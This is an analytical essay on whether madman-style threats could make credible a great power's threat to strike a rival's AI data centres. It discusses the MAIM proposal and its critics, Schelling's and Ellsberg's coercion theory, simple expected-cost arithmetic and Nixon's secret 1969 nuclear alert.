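# Madman theory and threats to strike a rival's AI facilities

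## Why threats to strike a rival's AI facilities are hard to believe

In the study of international politics, the madman theory holds that a leader who seems irrational can make other governments believe a threat that a sane leader would not carry out. Its history lies mostly in the nuclear confrontations of the Cold War. In the last few years, analysts have begun to discuss a different threat that is hard to believe for the same reason. One great power tells another to stop building an advanced AI system, or it will attack the data centres (huge buildings full of computer chips) that the system needs. If both countries have nuclear weapons, the threatened country may doubt that a sane leader would carry out the attack.

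Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea of such attacks to a wide audience in 2023. He wrote in TIME that countries that had signed a ban on advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts. Washington think tanks now discuss the option too. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, considered how the United States should respond if China were first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggested sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, and listed missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option.

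Within days, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times responded with *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which called the idea a dangerous delusion and pointed out that both countries are nuclear powers. This is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think, since a government that took the threat seriously would also have good reason to call it a fantasy in public. But the risk of nuclear war is the obvious objection, and much of the expert debate is about whether it holds.

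### Coercion, and why stopping a project is harder than preventing one

*Coercion* is the use of threats to change what another state does. Most of its vocabulary comes from Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) explains for military readers. Coercion includes *deterrence*, which means threatening harm to keep a state from starting something, and *compellence*, a word Schelling coined, which means threatening harm to make a state stop or reverse something it is already doing. In both, the target decides whether to comply. Schelling contrasted this with *brute force*, where the attacker takes or destroys what it wants. A government that bombs a rival's data centre without warning is using brute force, while one that threatens to bomb it unless the rival closes it is attempting coercion.

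Whether a threat works depends a great deal on *credibility*, which is how likely the target thinks the other side is to carry it out. It also depends on *assurance*, an often unspoken promise not to attack a target that complies. People tend to forget about assurance, but if the attack is coming either way, the target gains nothing by giving in.

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that the steps a government takes to make its threat more believable make its promise of restraint less believable. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma and illustrates it with four campaigns against nuclear weapons programmes. In the 1990s Iraq destroyed its programme and admitted inspectors, but never fully confessed. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end economic sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions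 without them, and he chose defiance. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* likewise treats a believable threat and a believable promise as necessary, and argues that whether the promise is believed depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint.

AI does not make such promises easier. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers devices that would automatically penalise the United States if it struck first, such as a switch that cuts power to crucial US military data centres. Even with such a device in place, the United States might be able to train new systems without the constraint.

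Threatening a rival to make it halt an AI project already under way is compellence, which scholars usually consider harder than deterrence. A state that gives in to a deterrent threat can claim it never meant to act, but giving in to a compellent threat is public, and leaders worry about what other rivals will demand next. The coercer also has to set a deadline. Schelling observed that the target cannot comply if the deadline is too soon and does not need to if it is too distant. This problem may be worse with an AI project, because a generous deadline could give the target time to finish the work. Finally, the coercer must explain how much compliance it wants and convince the target that the pressure will then stop.

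Compellence usually fails. Biddle reports Alexander Downes's conclusion, from five empirical studies, that it succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. Pauly cites success rates of 18, 29 and 31 percent for American threats, depending on how one counts. These rates don't show that deterrence works better, because when no attack follows a deterrent threat, nobody can be sure whether the threat prevented one or the other side never planned one. They do suggest that strength is not enough to make a threat succeed. In another count that Pauly cites, the stronger state got what it demanded only 36 percent of the time.

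### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for threatening AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might be able to dominate all others, and one that lost control of it might destroy everyone, including itself. They argue that either danger would lead rivals to sabotage the project, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from starting one.

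They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The resemblance is loose, because a state under MAIM acts early to stop a project it sees as a danger, rather than retaliating after an attack.

The attacks escalate in steps. The mildest is espionage, to find out what a rival is building. Next is covert sabotage, such as hackers quietly spoiling the training of a model. Then come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical strikes on the data centres, and finally threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. The credibility of a threat depends partly on which step it involves, because a government might be willing to corrupt a rival's software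 but unwilling to send missiles.

They also propose measures to keep the arrangement stable. States would make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and accept transparency and inspections. They would not harden their AI projects against attack, since a frightened rival that cannot sabotage a project has fewer mild options.

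Hendrycks and colleagues describe these threats as deterrence, but that is accurate only for a project that has not begun. If the forbidden activity is letting AI systems do AI research without human involvement, a threat made before a rival starts is deterrent, while the same threat made a month after it starts is compellent. AI companies improve their systems continuously, so a government could easily believe it was deterring something while its rival heard a demand to give up something it already had.

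### The critics and the replies

MIRI's governance team published its criticisms in April 2025. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney wrote another critique that discusses some of the same issues. Hendrycks answered his critics that September in an essay he wrote with Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre.

One complaint is that AI development lacks clear red lines, the points at which a state says it will act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that it has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify a strike. MIRI adds that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that trains a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it was trying to. Hendrycks has named one line, an "intelligence recursion" in which thousands of AI systems do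 AI research with full autonomy. MIRI thinks this line comes very late and leaves little margin for error once the recursion begins. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues more generally that a government will struggle to convey a clear threat against a future technology whose characteristics it cannot yet picture.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive the attack would have to be. A rival could also learn from early acts of sabotage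 that it had gone too far.

This is a decent answer as far as deterrence goes, although rivals may have had other reasons for leaving the American power grid alone. It is less convincing for compellence. A state can avoid a vague line by staying well back from it. A state under orders to stop needs to know what to switch off, and how much switching off will satisfy the other side. Biddle draws the same distinction for coercion generally: some vagueness can help a deterrent threat, while a compellent one may depend on precise language. (Whether a rival could see a violation, or check that a project had really halted, is a further difficulty.)

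MIRI expects sabotage to delay a rival's project and do little more. Developers who notice that a model has been corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Missiles would also have trouble hitting enough of the hardware. MIRI's essay mentions tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down but kept going, though MIRI admits that the sample is limited. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a data centre, move the training elsewhere or put the next facility underground.

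Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise an objection that seems more damaging: halting a project leaves the target about as badly off as an attack on it would, because the target loses the project either way. Complying means losing it for certain, while refusing means losing it only if the attack comes and succeeds. So even a fully believable threat might give the target no reason to comply, unless the attacker threatens something beyond the project. MIRI sees MAIM being pushed from denial (making the project fail) towards punishment (hurting the country in other ways), with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. That shift also makes threats less credible, because the attacker has more reason to abandon a threat painful enough to change the target's mind. MIRI allows that a cautious government might still hold back if it thought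 it would very likely lose a massive investment.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A rival that insists on racing must spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. If it keeps going through several rounds of sabotage, everyone learns how determined it is. They also think the critics underrate how exposed these projects are. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be buried easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. All of this may be true, and a delay could be well worth having. But much of it is an argument for sabotage rather than for threats of sabotage, because a rival can be slowed down without being persuaded to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja do claim that, in practice, no state would press on whatever the consequences against the response they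 describe, but the critics doubt this.

The risk of war is the most direct reason to doubt a threat to strike a rival's AI facilities. Wildeford and Delaney argue that other threats could deter a MAIM attack. They read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as saying that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they suppose that a missile strike on an American data centre would be more dangerous still. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who knew this might take a Chinese threat for a bluff. Governments currently regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Nobody really knows how such an attack would play out. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that how escalatory it would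 be depends on how much the victim's military relies on AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports them, treating escalation as a substantive downside of deterrence but finding that an unrestrained race also raises the risk. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather rely on mutual restraint and resilience than on threats of preventive war, which is war begun for fear of something worse later.

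The reply is reasonable about who would be to blame for a crisis, but it deals less with whether a leader would order a strike knowing how the victim could retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In a more recent case, Iran was the attacker. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon Web Services data centres and knocked American war-fighting capabilities offline. An attack on a data centre therefore need not lead to nuclear war, but it is unclear how reassuring this is when both sides have nuclear arsenals.

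### When a sane leader might mean it

A sane leader could carry out the threat if the alternative looked worse than war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, could prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Wildeford and Delaney are more doubtful that anyone will face that choice. When they wrote, they put China only about six months behind the United States and thought it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. They also expected that states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back against an opponent with better AI. If they are right, a rival's lead is bearable, and few leaders would risk a nuclear war over it.

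Work from 2026 gives some reasons why governments might nonetheless care. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns of an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, an expectation that can cause trouble even if it is false. Armed forces are also starting to depend on AI, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) judges it plausible that states will target the data centres that train and serve military systems, much as Cold War planners kept lists of airfields and missile silos. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds a significant gap in American strategy here and recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses if someone steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Its examples are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which are far milder than nuclear retaliation.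 These are analysts' views, and governments may weigh the matter differently.

The difficult case, and probably the more common one, is a government that cares a great deal about a rival's lead but not enough to accept a nuclear war. It can believably threaten to spoil a training run, but that may not be enough to make the rival stop. It can also threaten to bomb the data centres, but the rival's leaders can see that this would be a terrible idea and will expect a sensible opponent to back down. A madman strategy, in which a leader deliberately seems irrational or unpredictable, tries to remove that expectation by making the rival fear that the leader will order the attack anyway. It does not clarify the red line or make the promise of restraint easier to believe.

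## How seeming irrational could make a threat credible

The idea that a ruler can gain by seeming irrational is much older than nuclear weapons. Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it is sometimes very wise to pretend to be mad, as the political scientist Roseanne McManus notes in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019). American strategists began to analyze the idea carefully in the late 1950s, when they were trying to work out how a government could believably threaten a war that would ruin both sides. Two of them, Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Schelling, produced the version that scholars still start from.

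### Ellsberg's blackmailer

In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist who later leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, gave a series of public lectures in Boston called "The Art of Coercion." One of them, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, describes a simple game. A threatener makes a demand, the victim complies or resists, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes the victim. Ellsberg thought blackmail and deterrence both had this structure.

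Once the victim resists, the threat has failed, and carrying it out will hurt the threatener too. If the punishment is a nuclear war, he may lose nearly everything. A sane threatener would rather not carry out the threat, and the victim knows this and so resists.

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat credible. The threatener can bind himself, so that he no longer has a choice. He can put up a forfeit, something valuable that he will lose if he backs down. He can leave the victim unsure what the rational move would be. Or he can appear irrational, perhaps because he really is, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

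Ellsberg took up the last of these later that month in a lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness." He argued that when war would be very damaging, a blackmailer is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad." McManus credits him with seeing that being convincingly mad can mean two quite different things.

One way is to seem unpredictable. A victim who cannot predict what the blackmailer will do cannot rule anything out, and believes, in Ellsberg's words, that "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything." He might order an attack in a rage, or for no reason anyone can reconstruct afterwards. In more recent work on nuclear brinkmanship, McDermott makes the related point that human emotions can bring chance into a confrontation that theorists usually treat as a calculation of costs and benefits.

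The other is what Ellsberg called a deviation from normal payoffs, where a payoff is how good or bad an outcome is for the person concerned. This blackmailer is consistent and calculates well, but his preferences are extreme. He may be indifferent to the costs of war, or he may regard anything short of total victory as worthless. Game theorists would call him rational, though most people would call him mad if, say, he didn't mind a war that killed hundreds of thousands. His threats are believable because he would like to carry them out.

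Of the two kinds of madness, extreme preferences can produce more fear than unpredictability. If a leader's preferences are extreme enough, his opponents can be nearly certain that he will attack, whereas an unpredictable leader only might. Ellsberg thought unpredictability was most useful against a victim who would tolerate only a very small risk of war. A 1 percent chance of nuclear war is a powerful reason to give up something minor, but a much weaker reason to give up something the victim badly wants to keep. McManus expects that some opponents who would yield to the certainty of war would risk defying an erratic leader.

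### Why a rational leader might want to look irrational

Benefiting from irrationality seems paradoxical if being irrational means choosing badly. Schelling addressed this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he wrote that "it may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational."

A threat can succeed without being carried out. Suppose a leader could guarantee today that he would attack next month if his rival refused a demand. If the rival believed him and gave in, the leader would get what he wanted without attacking. In reality, he will be free to change his mind next month, so he would like to be, or at least seem like, someone who wouldn't reconsider.

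Schelling treated rationality as a bundle of separate abilities, including hearing messages, calculating correctly, having consistent values and controlling one's own agents. People can sometimes give up one of these abilities on purpose. A man who expects an extortionist could break the hand he signs cheques with so that he cannot pay. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. The law could protect potential victims, even though it sounds cruel, because pirates gain little by threatening people who cannot pay. The secret ballot similarly makes voters hard to intimidate because they cannot prove how they voted.

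These examples are all defences against threats. Ellsberg, too, said that madness could help on either side of the bargaining table. Schelling's favourite case was Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister who was in dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in the early 1950s. British and American diplomats warned him of terrible consequences for his country and could not tell whether he had understood them. That may have protected him from their threats, but Britain and the United States still backed the coup that removed him in 1953. A government told to halt an AI project could also try to seem unable to understand warnings or control its own companies, though its rival might still use force.

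In "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling used a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* to show how seeming irrational can make a threat credible. The character, a chemist who supplies explosives to a group of London anarchists, walks safely past the police every day because he carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on the detonator. A companion asks why the police would believe that he would blow himself up. The chemist answers that the explosives alone don't protect him, and that he is safe because the police believe he is willing to use them. To Schelling, it made little difference whether the man was a fanatic or was faking, since the belief protected him either way.

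However, the chemist is making a deterrent threat with an easy demand. He wants the police to leave him alone, and they can see that he has no reason to blow himself up if they do. That assurance is mostly built into his threat, but it isn't built into a leader's threat to make a rival shut down a project.

A leader can also raise the risk of disaster without seeming mad. History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* reproduces a classroom puzzle recalled by Michael Kinsley, who studied under Schelling at Harvard. Two people stand at the edge of a cliff, chained together at the ankle, and whoever gives in first loses a large prize. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can dance closer and closer to the edge, which only requires a willingness to run a greater risk of slipping. If he also seems slightly crazy, even the threat to jump becomes plausible.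 Dancing works because it creates real danger, whereas a reputation for madness could in principle frighten the other person without any.

Making a threat credible by seeming irrational depends on having a sane opponent. Schelling imagined an America that could make people believe it would start a general war over any minor breach of its rules. He thought it could threaten whatever it liked, so long as Soviet leaders were sensible enough to give way rather than ruin their country out of stubbornness. If the other side is stubborn or also pretending to be mad, the same threat could start the war it was meant to make unnecessary.

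### The target's choice

Whether the target gives in depends both on how likely an attack seems and on what the target expects to happen if it gives in.

Suppose that complying with the demand costs the target an amount *c*, and that a strike would cost it *L*. The target believes that the probability of a strike is *p* if it refuses and *q* if it complies. Refusing then has an expected cost of *pL*. Complying has an expected cost of *c + qL*, because the target pays the price of complying and might suffer the strike anyway. It does better to comply when *c + qL* is smaller than *pL*, which rearranges to:

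*p − q > c/L*

If the target completely trusts the coercer to hold back, *q* is zero, and the target gives in once *p* exceeds *c/L*. Strategists call this threshold the *critical risk*, the lowest probability of punishment at which a target prefers to give in. Ellsberg's 1 percent could be enough only if a strike would be more than a hundred times as bad for the target as complying. If *q* is above zero, *p* has to be higher by the same amount to have the same effect.

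In a made-up example, the target loses 20 by complying and 100 if it is struck, so the gap between *p* and *q* has to exceed 0.2. The target faces one of three leaders. The first seems sane. The second seems mad about the issue in dispute but fairly normal otherwise (situational madness). The third seems mad about everything (dispositional madness).

| How the leader seems | *p* (strike if the target refuses) | *q* (strike if it complies) | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of complying | The target's choice |
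|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 20 | Refuse |
| Mad about this issue | 0.40 | 0.05 | 40 | 25 | Comply |
| Mad about everything | 0.60 | 0.45 | 60 | 65 | Refuse |

The sane leader has a small chance of attacking because, as Schelling pointed out, even a responsible government cannot guarantee that it will stay moderate in every circumstance. A 5 percent risk of attack isn't enough to make the target accept a loss of 20 by complying. The leader who is mad about one issue raises the risk of attack much more if the target refuses than if it complies, so the target complies.

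The leader who is mad about everything makes the most believable threat of the three, but he still fails. The target thinks he is quite likely to attack whatever it does, so complying would make it only slightly safer. He faces the commitment problem, meaning he cannot make a promise of restraint believable. This is also a severe form of Pauly's assurance dilemma.

Schelling gave an example of this from his own family. He sometimes relied on a vague threat that he would get angry if his children misbehaved. The threat was making some impression on one child until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already."

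The numbers are not evidence about real leaders. The result assumes that the target compares expected losses, so a 40 percent risk is exactly twice as bad for it as a 20 percent risk. It also assumes that the target faces one demand and has only two options, and that a strike hurts it equally whether or not it has complied.

Changing the last two assumptions can reverse the answers. If the target expects a second demand as costly as the first, complying effectively costs 40 instead of 20. Its total cost of complying with the leader who is mad about one issue is then 45, more than the 40 it expects from refusing. But a country that has already closed its data centres may have less to lose from a later attack. If a strike after compliance would cost only 60, complying with the leader who is mad about everything costs 47 on average, and his threat succeeds.

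The harm from complying matters even more for AI. If Rehman and his colleagues are right that compliance hurts the target about as much as an attack, *c* is nearly as large as *L*. If complying did 80 units of harm and a strike did 100, the gap between *p* and *q* would have to exceed 0.8, and it is much smaller for both mad leaders. Threatening a wider war would raise *L*, but the target would then have to believe the larger threat. This application to AI is an inference from the arithmetic, since Ellsberg and Schelling were writing about other weapons.

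### Formal models and the risk of war

Several political scientists have built more careful models of bargaining with people who are, or might be, irrational. McManus reviews three that are directly relevant to the madman strategy.

Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo (2015) modelled a negotiation in which one player might be crazy. A crazy player makes unreasonable offers and always picks the most aggressive option. Because the other player can't be sure which type he faces, a rational player can imitate a crazy one, and Acharya and Grillo found that this sometimes improves his expected outcome. This is the clearest formal support for the strategy. But an imitator has to make unreasonable offers too, and his opponent may refuse them. If the opponent refuses because he wrongly thinks a crazy player is rational, the result is a fight.

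In Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff's (2017) evolutionary model of bargaining, preferences change over generations. Bargainers who are "irrationally tough" turn down low offers even when fighting would leave them worse off, yet they can flourish because they tend to get better bargains. This could explain why the temperament exists and why others might find it believable when they meet it. The model is less useful to a leader who has to fake toughness. Bargainers who really are tough also end up in fights that ordinary ones would have avoided by accepting a low offer.

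Andrew Kydd and McManus (2017) studied a state's promise not to attack if its demand is met, as well as its threat to attack if it isn't. In their model, the state can still attack after its rival has met the demand. They found that peaceful coercion can then be harder for a state that would lose less by fighting. Such a state makes more believable threats, but its target also worries about a later attack and hesitates to make concessions that would leave it weaker if one comes. The two sides in the model can divide what they are disputing in any proportion, so the difficulty does not come from an all-or-nothing demand.

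This result matters for the madman strategy because a leader who seems indifferent to casualties appears to his opponents to lose very little by going to war. It probably also matters for AI. If advanced AI is as important to national power as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, a state that halts its project is making the kind of concession that could leave it weaker in the next dispute.

McManus thinks the first two models support the madman theory, but warns that they rest on narrow definitions of madness and particular assumptions about how bargaining works. That seems right. The models show that the strategy can work in principle, but not how often a leader will meet the conditions it needs.

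In the example above, if the target's beliefs are accurate, the leader who is mad about one issue gets his demand met with only a 5 percent chance of a strike, the same chance as when the target refuses a sane leader. But the coercer doesn't know exactly how much the target values what it would give up. If the target values it at 40, it refuses, and the chance of a strike is 40 percent. A leader who is only pretending may not intend to attack, but once the target refuses, he must either start a war he doesn't want or let everyone see that he was acting.

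The target may also have the option of launching a preventive attack, which the arithmetic leaves out. Some opponents may decide that they can never be safe while an extremely aggressive leader is in power. McManus observes that if they think war is coming eventually, they may prefer to fight before the leader gets any stronger.

In a nuclear crisis the danger is more immediate, because seeming mad could provoke a first strike. Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a 1960 paper drawn from the Boston lectures, models a situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union each choose between launching an all-out attack and waiting. Soviet leaders would do better to strike first if they thought the probability of an American attack was above a certain threshold. A reputation for madness could therefore make an opponent give in or make it attack, and the leader who cultivates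 the reputation may not know which would happen first.

This kind of fear can also reinforce itself. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. One side fears an attack, the other fears what that fear might lead to, and a small initial probability of attack grows as each takes the other's fear into account. A leader who seems liable to attack at any moment raises that initial probability. An opponent who expects an attack anyway has a reason to act quickly, even if the leader thinks he is only applying pressure.

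### The strategists' own warnings

Neither Ellsberg nor Schelling recommended that the United States try any of this. Ellsberg wrote in his 2017 memoir that he had never expected the approach to appeal to an American leader and never thought it "remotely advisable under any circumstances." He told McManus by email that he had meant it as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

Schelling explained his doubts at the time. *The Art of Commitment* describes a 1959 meeting where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly "automatically" if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin. Khrushchev's colleagues repeated the word in chorus. The French general Pierre Gallois admired the performance and thought the United States needed something similar. Schelling replied that a country spending 50 billion dollars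 a year on defence ought to get something "a little less idiosyncratic." He thought a government that has to appear responsible in its foreign policy cannot seem impetuous forever about its most important decisions, and he did not want American threats to depend on people guessing the president's temper.

Schelling also doubted that the act would convince anyone. The Soviets would expect the Americans to reconsider and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance." Mossadegh or Conrad's chemist might be believed, but the American government would not. Actually becoming fanatical would solve this problem, but he thought that was a large sacrifice to make for a convincing threat.

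During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy declared that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere with a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. This contradicted his own policy of keeping military responses in proportion. Schelling found the threat not entirely incredible and thought Kennedy might have meant it. He also thought that merely announcing the policy must have made it somewhat more likely that a single nuclear explosion would lead to full-scale war. Leaders who make such threats may be making it harder for themselves to hold back, as well as frightening the other side.

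Schelling preferred what he called burning bridges, which means getting into a position where retreat is impossible. He gave the example of the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, who moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, close to the Communist-held mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so anyone who attacked the island could expect them to fight, whether or not Chiang seemed mad. It is hard to think of an equivalent for a threat to bomb an AI data centre. Troops on an island fight because someone attacks them, but if a rival carries on training a model, the government that made the threat still has to decide to start the violence. That may be why a madman strategy looks tempting in this case, though it doesn't weaken Schelling's objections.

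Ellsberg gave this account of his motives decades later, when he had good reason to distance himself from the idea. But the historian Jeffrey Kimball, writing for History News Network, reaches a similar conclusion about the whole group of strategists at Harvard and the RAND Corporation. As far as he can tell, they analysed and criticised the strategy in the late 1950s without advocating it.

One of the critics was Henry Kissinger, at whose Harvard seminar Ellsberg had lectured on blackmail and madness. In a 1957 book, Kissinger attacked the view that the United States could deter its enemies by refusing to say when it would fight, because such ambiguity might convince an enemy that the Americans did not intend to resist at all. This is a serious problem for Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer, whose opponent may likewise decide that he will do nothing. According to Kimball, Kissinger adopted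 the madman theory only when he went to work for Richard Nixon.

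## Nixon's secret nuclear alert of October 1969

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and wanted to end the Vietnam War quickly, without seeming to lose it. Over the next ten months, he and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, tried to scare North Vietnam and its backer, the Soviet Union, into making concessions. They finally put much of the American nuclear force on a worldwide alert, which they kept secret from the public and never properly explained to the generals who ran it. So many documents have come out that historians can follow this madman strategy almost from the first idea to the disappointing result.

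### The lesson of Korea

Nixon was vice president when the Korean War ended in 1953, and President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, believed they had frightened China into ending it. In 1956 Dulles claimed in Life magazine that he had sent Beijing an unmistakable nuclear warning. He had supposedly passed it through Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister. Eisenhower repeated the story to President Lyndon Johnson in February 1965 and said the warning had been decisive.

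Johnson's officials then checked and found no document in which anyone had threatened China so specifically, only some messages that a reader could conceivably have taken that way. According to Dulles's own notes, he told Nehru that the United States would probably make a stronger military effort if the armistice talks failed, and he assumed that Nehru would tell the Chinese. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball, who wrote a book about Nixon's alert, published these papers. In *Electronic Briefing Book No. 517* (2015), they think the warnings were probably not critical to ending the war, even if they reached Mao Zedong in the form Washington wanted, so the success from which Nixon drew his lesson may never have happened.

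### Haldeman's story

The name "madman theory" comes from *The Ends of Power*, the 1978 memoir of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. Haldeman recalled Nixon telling him, as they walked on a beach during the 1968 election campaign, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob." Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to stop the war. His people would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would soon be begging for peace. According to Haldeman, Nixon modeled the idea on Eisenhower's handling of Korea.

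Haldeman is probably right about the idea, but his record of Nixon's words may not be exact. He published the story about ten years after the walk, with a co-author, and after his conviction for his part in the Watergate scandal. The wording is also suspiciously neat. But papers from the time support the gist. In March 1969 Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum, probably drafted by his aide Morton Halperin, which recommended making the Soviets worry that "we are losing our patience and may get out of control." In 1972 Kissinger told a Defense Department official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think the Americans might be crazy. However, the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that the theory rarely comes up in other known conversations.

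The two accounts describe different kinds of madness. Haldeman describes Nixon as obsessed and quick-tempered, while Kissinger describes him as a gambler who keeps raising the stakes, which a sane person might also do. Most of what the White House did in 1969 seems closer to Kissinger's account.

### A feint and a deadline

A week after taking office, Nixon had lunch at the Pentagon with Kissinger, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They discussed military actions that might jar North Vietnam into being more forthcoming at the Paris peace talks. By 21 February Wheeler's staff had a list of "dramatic steps," any of which could be real or fake. One was a combined airborne and amphibious operation against the North. Another, a "technical escalation," amounted to hinting at nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, partly by sending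 weapons experts to visit the Far East. Laird passed the list on to Kissinger, but added that he was more impressed by its disadvantages than by its chances of moving the talks forward.

Nixon began the secret bombing of communist bases in Cambodia that March. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* reports that Kissinger's assistant, Alexander Haig, had listed such bombing as one possible way to signal that America intended to escalate. When the talks remained deadlocked, Nixon and Kissinger tried a bluff. They had the Navy practise laying mines in the Philippines and the Gulf of Tonkin, hoping that Hanoi would expect the Americans to close Haiphong, its main port. The plan's stated aim was to create a "state of indecision" among North Vietnam's leaders.

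The bluff did not intimidate Hanoi, but it alarmed Walter Pincus and Norman Paul, two investigators working for the US Senate who were able to walk around the Navy's base at Subic Bay asking questions. In August they learned that the Navy had shipped 1,000 mines there. The officer in charge told them the exercise was routine, but they didn't believe him, partly because they remembered that Nixon had talked during his campaign about mining Haiphong.

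By then Nixon had also made a direct threat. On 15 July he met Jean Sainteny, a Frenchman who was to carry an unwritten warning to Hanoi that if the talks had produced no solution by 1 November, Nixon would be obliged to turn to "measures of great consequence and force" and would use any means necessary. This is a textbook compellent threat, with a demand and a deadline. Because it was private, the North Vietnamese could have given in without public humiliation, and Nixon could let the deadline pass without most Americans knowing there had been one.

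The threat fitted badly with what Kissinger had told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, on 14 May. Kissinger had said that Nixon could accept any political system in South Vietnam, provided a "fairly reasonable interval" followed the agreement. As Burr and Kimball explain, the interval would disguise the part American policy had played if South Vietnam later collapsed. The offer could be seen as a useful assurance, since it meant the communists would not have to give up for good. But it also suggested that Nixon badly wanted to leave, as did the first American troop withdrawals that summer. An opponent who expects the coercer to leave soon may decide to wait.

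### Duck Hook

The threatened attack had the code name Duck Hook. It began in July as a 50-page Navy plan to mine Haiphong using one, two or three aircraft carriers. Kissinger and his aides then decided mining would not be enough, and by early October the plan included bombing cities and industry in North Vietnam.

A paper from mid-September went further and included two nuclear options. One was to close three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos with "clean" nuclear weapons, which probably meant small airbursts with little fallout. The other was to use nuclear weapons on two railway lines into China. The National Security Archive believes this was perhaps the only time Nixon's White House planners put nuclear options on paper. The hints about nuclear weapons therefore had some planning behind them, though this does not show that Nixon was ready to use them.

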